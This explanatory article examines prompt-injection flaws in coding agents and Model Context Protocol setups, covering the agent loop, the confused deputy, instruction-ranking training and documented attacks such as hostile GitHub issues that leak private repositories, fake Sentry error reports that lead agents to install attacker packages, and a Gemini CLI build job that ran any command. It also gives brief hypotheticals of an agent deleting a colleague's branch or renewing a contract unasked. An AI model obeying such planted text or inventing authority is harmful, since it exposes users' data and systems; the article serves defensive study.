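# Security flaws in coding agents and Model Context Protocol integrations: how untrusted content comes to drive privileged actions

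## How coding agents and MCP servers turn text into actions

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work by using tools in a loop to read and edit files, run commands and call outside services. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) are well-known examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, often over dozens of steps, on the developer's machine or on a server. Many agents also connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and handed to a fund under the Linux Foundation a year later. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries.

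A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as bug reports, web pages, error logs and descriptions of other people's tools. It can also read private code, use saved credentials and run commands, none of which the people who wrote that text can do. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed many flaws in which a stranger's text led an agent to use this access in ways the user did not want. Judging these flaws and the defences against them requires knowing how text becomes a command on a computer.

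### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python. Its one tool runs shell commands, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex uses written policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces on files, network and processes) on three platforms. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent scores in the same range on a standard bug-fixing benchmark as systems a thousand times its size. A model needs very little code around it to act, and most of the rest, including nearly all of the security, is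 up to whoever builds the harness.

The harness starts each pass through the loop by assembling the context, the text the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's harness, Codex, adds several items before the user's first message. These are the vendor's instructions, a definition of every available tool, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the current folder. Most of these items carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) indicating how much weight the model should give them. However, the roles are labels, and the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

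Claude Code loads a similar mixture into its context: a project instruction file, notes it saved in earlier sessions, and the names of MCP tools. Anthropic points out that some of what enters the context never appears in the user's terminal.

The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the loop, or proposes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A call to the shell tool, for instance, contains the command to run, but the model does not execute this or any other call itself.

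Next the harness checks the request against the user's settings. In the version of the loop that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for developers, users can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require approval each time. They can also add scripts that intercept, change or stop a call before it runs. If the harness refuses the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the call passes, the harness runs it.

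Finally, the harness appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. Bolin explains that in Codex the old context is an exact prefix of the new one. A web page that the agent fetched on its third step is therefore still part of the model's input on its fortieth, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. The harness replaces the context with a shorter summary only when the context nears the model's limit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then be lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in the project's instruction file.

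### How MCP adds tools from elsewhere

A harness has built-in tools, usually for files, search and the shell. MCP is a common way to add more, and eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support it. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the AI application, such as Claude Code or the editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data, such as access to a database, a chat service or a code-hosting site. To connect to each server, the host creates a separate component called a client. The host is also responsible for security policy and user consent.

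MCP servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, which differ mainly in who or what triggers them. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of server features describes prompts as user-controlled templates that a person picks, often by typing a slash command. Resources are data, such as file contents or a project's history, that the application attaches. Tools are functions that the model can call by itself. The protocol's draft specification for tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol leaves the design of any such check to the application.

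A tool travels from server to model in a few steps. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and each one arrives with a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the inputs it expects. The host merges the tools of all connected servers into a single registry for the model. When the model requests one, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation, as the Model Context Protocol documentation lays out. The people behind a server thus get text into the context twice, in the tool's description before the model has called anything, and again in whatever the tool returns. (Claude Code holds back full definitions until the model needs a tool, so at first only tool names and the server's general instructions take up space.)

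By design, a server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers, but text from different servers still enters the same model context. In the documentation's travel-planning example, a template from a travel server leads the model to call a weather tool on a different server. The Model Context Protocol project presents this as the benefit of connecting several servers. The benefit is real, but it also means that text from one server can trigger an action on another.

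MCP has two standard ways of connecting, called transports, and they differ in where the server runs and how it gets its credentials.

The first, stdio, is for local servers and is named after a program's standard input and output streams. The host runs a command from the user's configuration to launch the server as a subprocess (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). The server is an ordinary program on the user's machine and runs under the user's account unless someone has confined it. It takes its credentials from its environment, often in the form of a token that the user pasted into a settings file. As of January 2026, the sandbox in Codex applied only to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

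Remote servers use HTTP, and one server typically serves many users. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a login process for these servers. The user approves the connection in a browser, an authorization server issues an access token meant for that MCP server, and the client sends the token with every request. The token lets the client make requests on the user's behalf, within the scope the user granted. Authorization is optional in the protocol, so a remote server may accept requests from anyone. The July 2026 revision tightened several rules for servers that use authorization.

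With either transport, the credentials normally belong to the user or to whoever set up the agent. A request to delete a file looks the same to the server whether it was prompted by the user's instructions or by text on a web page.

### What an agent can reach

On a developer's machine, a coding agent can reach nearly everything the developer can. Anthropic says Claude Code can access files in the project folder, files elsewhere with the user's permission, the project's version history, the browser and any MCP servers the user has connected. It can also use the terminal to run "any command you could run". A shell command can read any file that the user's account can read, so without a sandbox the project folder limits only the file tools. Developers' accounts also tend to hold keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials and command-line programs that are already signed in to company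 services. How much of this the agent may use without asking depends on the user's permission settings.

Agents also run in automated build systems, known as continuous integration (CI). These systems start a job in response to events in a repository, such as a new commit, a proposed change or, in some configurations, a new issue. The machine that runs the job is usually temporary and has no personal files on it, but it has a copy of the code and a token for the repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job and limits it to that repository, and the project's maintainers can narrow its permissions. They may also add other secrets, such as the key for publishing new versions of a package to all its users.

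A build job therefore often has access to less than a developer's laptop does, but some of what it can access matters to far more people. Nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. Where new issues trigger jobs, a stranger can start the agent at any time by opening one.

### A harmless example

Suppose a developer maintains a public GitHub library that reads and checks dates. The developer's coding agent has a shell and a local MCP server for GitHub. The server uses a token that the developer created for all purposes, so it covers private repositories as well as public ones. GitHub's classic personal access tokens work this way when they have the `repo` scope. A user opens an issue reporting that the library rejects 29 February 2028, a valid date. The developer asks the agent to look into the newest issue and fix it.

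| Step | Tool call | What enters the context | Who could have written it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | None | Standing instructions, tool definitions, the project's instruction file | The agent's vendor, the MCP server's authors, anyone who can change the project's files |
| Request | None | The developer's message | The developer |
| 1 | List the open issues | Issue titles and account names | Anyone with a GitHub account |
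| 2 | Read the newest issue | The full report and the comments under it | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| 3 | Search the project and open the file that checks dates | Source code, including its comments | The project's contributors |
| 4 | Edit the file and run the tests in the shell | Confirmation of the edit, then the test output | Contributors, and authors of the libraries that the project uses |
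| 5 | Propose the change on GitHub | GitHub's confirmation | GitHub, repeating text from the agent |
| End | None | A short summary for the developer | The model |

The harness checks each call, the tests pass, and the developer gets a working fix for leap years. The text of the issue determines which file the agent opens and what it changes there, as the developer wants. The agent could not do the job if nothing in the issue affected its actions.

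The agent had much more access than the task required. To fix the bug, it needed permission to read issues in one public repository, propose a change there, and edit and test one folder of code. It could also have used the token to read all the developer's private repositories and the shell to read the rest of the developer's files. None of the five steps used that extra access, but the agent kept it throughout the task. An issue containing hostile instructions would have entered the context at the same step, and through the same tool, as the report about leap years.

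### Indirect prompt injection and the CVE catalogue

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. The programmer Simon Willison popularized the broader term, prompt injection, in September 2022, and at first it mostly described people typing input that overrode an application's instructions. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the victim's application and can instead leave text where the victim's model will look, such as on a web page or in a code repository. Assistants in early 2023 had few ways to act on what they read, but coding agents can now usually run shell commands.

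Many of the flaws disclosed since then are listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public register of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier made up of a year and a number, names the affected product and usually the affected versions, and briefly describes the flaw. Software companies and other authorised organisations assign the identifiers. Many entries also include an estimated severity score from 0 to 10, which does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The catalogue works best for defects that a company can fix in a new version of its product. There may be no entry when a company regards a behaviour as a general limitation of language models or the result of a user's own settings, so the number of CVEs is only a rough guide to how many ways there are to misuse an agent.

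## The common cause: outsiders' text and the user's authority meet in one model

Security researchers often trace the flaws in coding agents to a single weakness in how these systems fit together. Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. The agent's context contains text that outsiders wrote.
2. The model gives no guarantee of treating that text as data and ignoring any instructions in it.
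3. Tool calls run with the user's standing authority, whatever prompted them.
4. No deterministic check ties an action to the party who asked for it. (A deterministic check is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer every time.)

If all four premises hold, an outsider who can write to one of the agent's sources can sometimes use the user's authority. The premises don't establish how often, since a model that resists 999 of 1,000 hostile issues still fits premise 2. All four are necessary, so a defence that makes any one of them false blocks this route, and a flaw that arises without one of them has a different cause.

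### The issue example with a hostile author

In a variation on the date-checking library example, the developer has the same agent, shell and GitHub token, and again asks the agent to fix whatever the newest issue reports. This time the stranger who opened the issue wants to see the developer's private code. The stranger describes the leap-year bug accurately in the issue, but also asks for material from one of the developer's private repositories to be included in the public fix.

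The agent lists the open issues and reads the newest one, which puts the stranger's text into the context (premise 1). This also happened in the harmless version, so nothing has gone wrong yet. The model now has to determine what the task involves. It may treat the request for a file in a private repository as unrelated to the date bug, and either ignore it or mention it to the developer. Or it may treat the request as part of the task and propose a tool call to read the private file (premise 2).

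In that case the MCP server sends the request to GitHub with the developer's all-purpose token (premise 3). The harness has checked that the user's settings allow the tool, and GitHub has checked that the token is valid for the repository. Neither has any record that a stranger prompted the request (premise 4). The agent then fixes the bug and includes the private material in its proposed change, and the stranger reads it on a public page.

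The harness, the MCP server and GitHub all worked as designed, and the model acted on text in its context, as it normally does. It is therefore hard to say which company has a bug to fix.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority because a less privileged party led it to. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write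 because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious patches. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write to its own directory either, since some users might have legitimate access to files there. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler its extra licence. Tymshare then added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

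Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority apart. *Confused Deputy*, lecture slides from the University of Texas, attributes the incident to too much ambient authority, meaning access that applies to everything a program does, regardless of who or what prompted the action.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are transferable rights to perform a certain action on a certain resource. Instead of a file name, the user gives the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics file. A user who has no right to change the billing records has no capability to give the compiler for those records. This blocks the attack without a special rule, because a file's name alone no longer grants access to it.

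A coding agent with a broad token is in much the same position as the compiler, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or a tool's output, whereas the compiler's user made the request explicitly.

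Hardy's remedy carries over only partly to agents because a model's decisions are unpredictable. A programmer could change every line in the compiler's source code that writes debugging output so that it uses the capability the user supplied. A model has no such lines to change, so if it holds capabilities for a public and a private repository at the same time, a stranger's text can still lead it to use the wrong one. Capabilities protect the developer only if something other than the model decides which ones the agent gets for the task.

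Some writers use "confused deputy" more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it when the agent's own user lacks permission, as when an employee asks an agent with administrator access for everyone's salaries. This sense is closer to Hardy's story, but it excludes the hostile issue, where the developer is allowed to read the private code and the stranger is not a user of the agent. The broader sense covers both cases and is more useful for coding agents.

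### Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent

A developer could try to make premise 1 false. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical coding agent that works across a company's internal systems and reads only data whose authors the company trusts. A filter checks who wrote each source, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks.

This could suit a company working on its own code, but an open-source maintainer would lose a lot. The date library's agent could no longer read users' bug reports or much of the web. It also couldn't read the documentation and error messages of other people's packages, unless the maintainer decided to trust those packages' authors. For most everyday coding work, premise 1 holds because the developer wants it to.

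### Training models to rank instructions

Most of the research has addressed premise 2. In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's current ranking puts tool outputs last, and a model should follow a lower-level instruction only if it does not conflict with a higher-level one. The scheme does not require models to ignore every instruction in a tool's output. Willison's summary of the proposal, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, is that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and refusing them all may give users a worse product. For example, a coding agent would be less useful if it ignored a project's notes on how to run its tests.

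*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how OpenAI builds such training. In each exercise, a message from a privileged role sets a simple constraint, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a message from a less privileged role is written to make the model break it. A short script checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if it kept to the constraint. With this training, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user messages but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. OpenAI also found that the model better resisted malicious instructions in tool outputs. The training does not guarantee resistance, however, and OpenAI calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

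Current models vary widely in how well they keep to the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study for the security vendor HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. In the coding scenarios, the conflicting instruction is in a project's readme file, which the agent has to read to do its task. On average, the configurations followed the higher-ranked instruction 84.6% of the time when a user's message conflicted with a system message, but only 69.6% when the conflict came from a tool's output. On the tool conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

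The 69.6% average makes the security problem look somewhat worse than it is. Models did worst at resisting instructions to change the format or language of their answer (49.8%), where failure rarely matters much. They did better at refusing to disclose information (80.3%) or take unauthorised actions (77.7%). But the average model still failed about a fifth of the tests that resemble the hostile issue.

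In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for these failures. They placed identical passages under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. When they used the classifier on other text, it responded mostly to style. It classified text that sounded like a user's message as one even when the text was labelled as a tool's output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. At least in the models they studied, the role label is one of several clues the model uses to identify who is speaking, and an outsider controls most of the others.

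### Filters, and attackers who adapt

Another way to defend premise 2 is to put a filter in front of the model, usually a smaller model that blocks any incoming text that looks like an attack. Vendors often advertise that such products catch 95% of attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, replies that in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker who fails can reword the text and try again, and tests with a fixed list of attacks do not measure this.

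Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get round a model's rules). The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers chose an attack for each defence that could adapt to it. Their automated attacks propose a text, score how well it works, and use the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

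Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences only change the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks got past these as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%. Human testers beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

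The researchers had advantages that someone posting a hostile issue may lack. They deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger on GitHub sees only what the agent does in public, although many attackers could rehearse on their own copy of the same product. The models tested are also at least a year old, and newer ones seem much harder to fool. Willison reports a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code with three recent models. Results like this make the outcome in the argument's conclusion rarer, but they do not make premise 2 false, since several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored close to perfect on earlier tests.

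### Why databases could solve injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type something that the database will run as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value to fill a gap, whatever it contains.

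The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that parameterised queries work because a database distinguishes commands from data, while inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C advises developers to reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

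The tasks also differ. A website's programmer knows the command before the visitor types anything, whereas the developer of the date library did not know which file needed fixing until the agent had read the issue. Even a model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would have to let the stranger's report influence what it did next, and a false report could still lead it to the wrong file. Some designs, such as CaMeL, come closer to a parameterised query by settling the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, but they suit tasks whose steps the user can foresee.

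### Narrowing the authority and checking each action

Premise 3 depends on how people set up the agent, so it is much easier to change. If the developer had limited the token to the one public repository, the hostile issue could not have exposed private code on GitHub, even if the model had followed its instructions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the general principle that a valid credential gives an agent access to a system but does not authorise everything it might do there. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Even if the agent tries to comply, fixed policies block the unsafe changes, and the agent is authorised to propose a fix but not to merge it.

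David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. In the date example, the agent would have only the stranger's rights after opening the issue. It could read the public code and propose a change, but it could not access the private repositories or run the tests on the developer's machine, because the stranger has no right to do either. The rule is sound for security, but many developers would find it too restrictive for daily work.

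Even if harnesses check every tool call, that may not refute premise 4, because they may check only which tools an agent can use, not whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) draws this distinction and examines the source code of three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three can restrict the list of tools, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that used a permitted tool and a well-formed account number to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account.

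Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on a list the shop's operator had written in advance. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model with access to the reasons earlier calls had failed. The list has to come from somewhere the model cannot influence, or the text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the list. This approach works for payouts, where an operator can name the legitimate accounts, but is harder to apply to a shell, where a developer cannot list every command a task might need.

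ScopeGate still has no record of who asked for a payment. It would block payments to the attacker's account and allow payments to the shop's own account, whoever asked, so it limits the damage without making premise 4 false. To make it false, a system would have to record where each request came from and keep that record through every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* shows how easily the record is lost. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message there asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the user's read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential, with nothing to show that the request came from an email.

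### Two working tests

Willison's lethal trifecta, from June 2025, is the best-known test for a dangerous set-up, and developers can apply it more quickly than the four premises. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, an attacker can trick it into fetching the data and sending it off. Willison advises removing one of the three and considers the way out the easiest to cut. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach and limits outgoing network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

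Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, builds on the trifecta. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (alter a file or an account, for example) or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

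Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because the trifecta covers only data theft. A hostile issue may lead an agent to delete files or weaken a security check without sending anything out. Willison soon added a reservation to the piece, because Meta's diagram had labelled every pair of properties "safe" even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. Meta has since revised the diagram.

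| What happens | Caught by the lethal trifecta? | Caught by the Rule of Two? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hostile issue leads an agent to publish private code | Yes | Yes |
| A hostile issue leads an agent to delete private files, with no way to send data out | No | Yes |
| A hostile web page leads an agent with no private access to post spam | No | No |
| Planted text leads an agent that can only read to give its user false advice | No | No |
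| An agent that reads only trusted text deletes the wrong branch | No | No |

Meta acknowledges most of these gaps. It lists agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in an agent's answers as problems the rule does not solve, and warns that people may approve requests without reading them.

For coding agents, the bigger difficulty is that a normal set-up fails both tests. The agent in the date example can read strangers' issues, open private repositories and post in public, and so can many agents on developers' laptops. The tests help developers see that such a set-up is dangerous and decide what to remove. They are less useful to a developer who needs all three properties for the job and will not read every approval request.

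### Where the common cause ends

Some accidents look like these attacks but have a different cause. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a repository, and the agent deletes a branch (a separate line of work on the code) that a colleague still needed. Premise 1 fails here because the agent went too far on its own, without any influence from an outsider's text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that an agent should infer helpful steps but "should not invent new authority". OpenAI gives the example of an agent that handles invoices, finds that a subscription is about to lapse, and renews it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

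Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and some defences against injection do not stop accidents. Ranking instructions by source would not have prevented the branch deletion, and neither would a filter, because there was no hostile text to find. Narrower permissions help in both cases because they apply regardless of why the agent acted.

If the agent instead deleted the branch because a stranger's comment called it obsolete, someone with no right to delete the branch has caused its deletion, and all four premises apply. This is true even if the stranger made an honest mistake, because the argument does not depend on anyone's intentions. If the comment came from a colleague who was allowed to delete the branch, nobody has gained any authority, and the deletion is an ordinary misunderstanding.

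A malicious dependency falls outside the common cause for another reason. Dependencies are other people's packages that a project uses, and some can run code as soon as someone installs them. That code can steal the developer's credentials whether the developer or an agent installed the package. The attack doesn't require a model to misread anything, so it doesn't depend on premise 2, and neither do many ordinary bugs in MCP servers. This kind of attack is a Trojan horse, which Hardy called the "companion problem" of the confused deputy. A program runs with the authority of the person who runs it, and a malicious program can simply use that authority. Ambient authority makes both Trojan horses and confused deputies worse.

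The two can also occur in one attack. Willison describes a package whose instructions tell developers to fetch files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. The instructions look like ordinary set-up notes, and Willison doubts that Claude Code's action classifier, a model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place, could detect the danger. Until the harness runs the command, the attack depends on the common cause, and a permission prompt or a model more likely to refuse might stop it. After that, the malicious code runs under the developer's account and no longer depends on the model, so only limits on what the process can reach will contain it.

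## Instructions planted in issues, error reports and web pages

Indirect prompt injection can work through legitimate tools that work as intended. The tools accurately return the data the agent asked for, but an outsider wrote some of that data. The attacker therefore doesn't need to break into an MCP server or persuade the user to install a malicious one.

### A public issue and private repositories

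The hostile issue in the date-library example closely resembles one used in a real demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, connected Anthropic's chat application Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue about the game, and the researchers opened one that contained instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

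Claude read the issue, opened the private repositories, and proposed a change to the public one. Anyone could read the proposal, which disclosed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The issue didn't look much like an attack. In the version Willison reproduces in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the writer praises the project, complains that its author is not widely recognised, and suggests a remedy that involves reading the author's other repositories. A model could easily mistake this for a request to improve the documentation.

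Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent when it tried to access a private repository. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead.

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the MCP server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server. The server was designed to use the owner's account, which gave it access to private repositories. Invariant Labs recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and offered an example rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules. The one-repository rule would have stopped the leak, but it would hinder developers whose work spans several repositories.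 It also would not stop an attacker from using an issue to mislead the agent within a single repository, for instance into weakening a security check.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a different protection to its MCP server, a free scan that checks tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common way for a planted instruction to make an agent post a credential publicly. It would not have caught the leak in the demonstration, because salaries and proprietary code lack the recognisable format that most credentials have. The scan also doesn't change which issues the agent reads.

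### Fake error reports

Sentry is a service that collects crash reports from software. Many of these reports come from website visitors' browsers, so the key for sending them has to be in code that every visitor downloads. Sentry calls this key a Data Source Name (DSN) and documents it as safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them. Before coding agents, a stranger with the key could do little more than fill a dashboard with false errors.

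Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a stranger can use the same key to send instructions to a developer's agent, a technique the company calls agentjacking. The researchers submitted a false error with text formatted like Sentry's own advice on resolving a problem. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, then used its own shell tool to run the command the report recommended. The command installed a package that Tenet controlled, which ran with the developer's permissions and checked which credentials it could access.

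The developer wanted the error fixed, and the false advice in the error report seemed to explain how. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. That instruction is hard to follow because an agent has to rely on the error report to investigate the error.

Press coverage usually gives a success rate of 85%, but accounts differ on what Tenet Security measured. Infosecurity Magazine gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) gives it for Claude Code alone. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in "controlled testing", and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. TechSpective (2026) says these agents belonged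 to more than 100 organisations.

Tenet's 85% success rate probably comes from agents it ran itself, and would depend on the models, permissions and wording it chose. If many of the agents were instead in everyday use, with settings chosen by their owners, the result means more than a laboratory demonstration would. But Tenet would have needed a count of failures to calculate the rate, and an agent that ignored the false report would have sent it no signal. In the July 2026 evaluation of Claude Code, every attempt failed, and neither figure is the probability that an attack would succeed against a particular developer's set-up.

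The other widely repeated figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, counts organisations with a public key that would accept a false report. Tenet did not establish that all of them connect a coding agent to Sentry or allow it to run commands, and the attack needs both. Tenet also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells security for AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch about a week after the report came out.

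Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. According to a separate essay, also titled *Agentjacking* (2026), Sentry acknowledged the report the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests, which an attacker could avoid by changing the wording. This account of Sentry's reply comes only from Tenet, and Sentry had published no statement when the essay appeared in mid-June.

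Sentry may have meant that error monitoring gives it no reliable way to reject false reports while keeping real ones, because a false report arrives with the same key and in the same format as a real crash in a visitor's browser. The key can't be kept secret because it is in code that visitors download. Sentry also can't simply block reports that contain instructions, since genuine error messages often tell developers what to run. Even a genuine crash report may include text that a visitor typed into the page just before it failed.

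These difficulties mostly affect the service that receives the reports, and Sentry has more options in its MCP server, which prepares the text for the model. The server could label the fields that outsiders can fill and remove formatting that makes their text look like Sentry's own advice. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by style, so plainer text might make the attack less effective. But it would not stop the attack, because a plain sentence can still recommend a harmful command.

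Callahan, citing VentureBeat, lists other services with a similar weakness: Datadog (monitoring), PagerDuty (alerts) and Jira (tracking work). Anyone who can publish a web page can also plant instructions for agents that visit it. The essay *Agentjacking* describes a test by the security company Backslash, in which an MCP tool collected information about a web page for the coding agent Cursor. Here too, the tool worked correctly, but hidden text on the page led Cursor to run shell commands that sent the user's keys to a remote server.

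### An unattended agent in a build system

Google uses its coding agent, Gemini CLI, to label the issues that people open on Gemini CLI's own public repository. The agent reads each new issue in a build job, which runs in a mode that approves every tool call automatically.

In May 2026, Lisichkin, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, first reported in *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026) that in automatic mode the harness ignored the job's list of permitted tools. A stranger's issue could therefore lead the agent to run any command. SecurityWeek reports Pillar's assessment that an attacker could then have gained full write access to the repository and modified the code that Google ships to every user. Google changed the harness to enforce the list.

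The fix did not protect Google's own job. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that the job still listed its permitted tools under an old setting name, which the current version of Gemini CLI no longer read. The list should have limited the agent to reading files and printing text. Because the harness found no valid list, it allowed every tool.

The job also stored a file on its temporary machine that could be used to log in to Google Cloud. The account behind that login could impersonate every other service account in the same project, including one with the powerful Editor role. Someone with no access to Google's systems could therefore gain control of most of the project by opening an issue.

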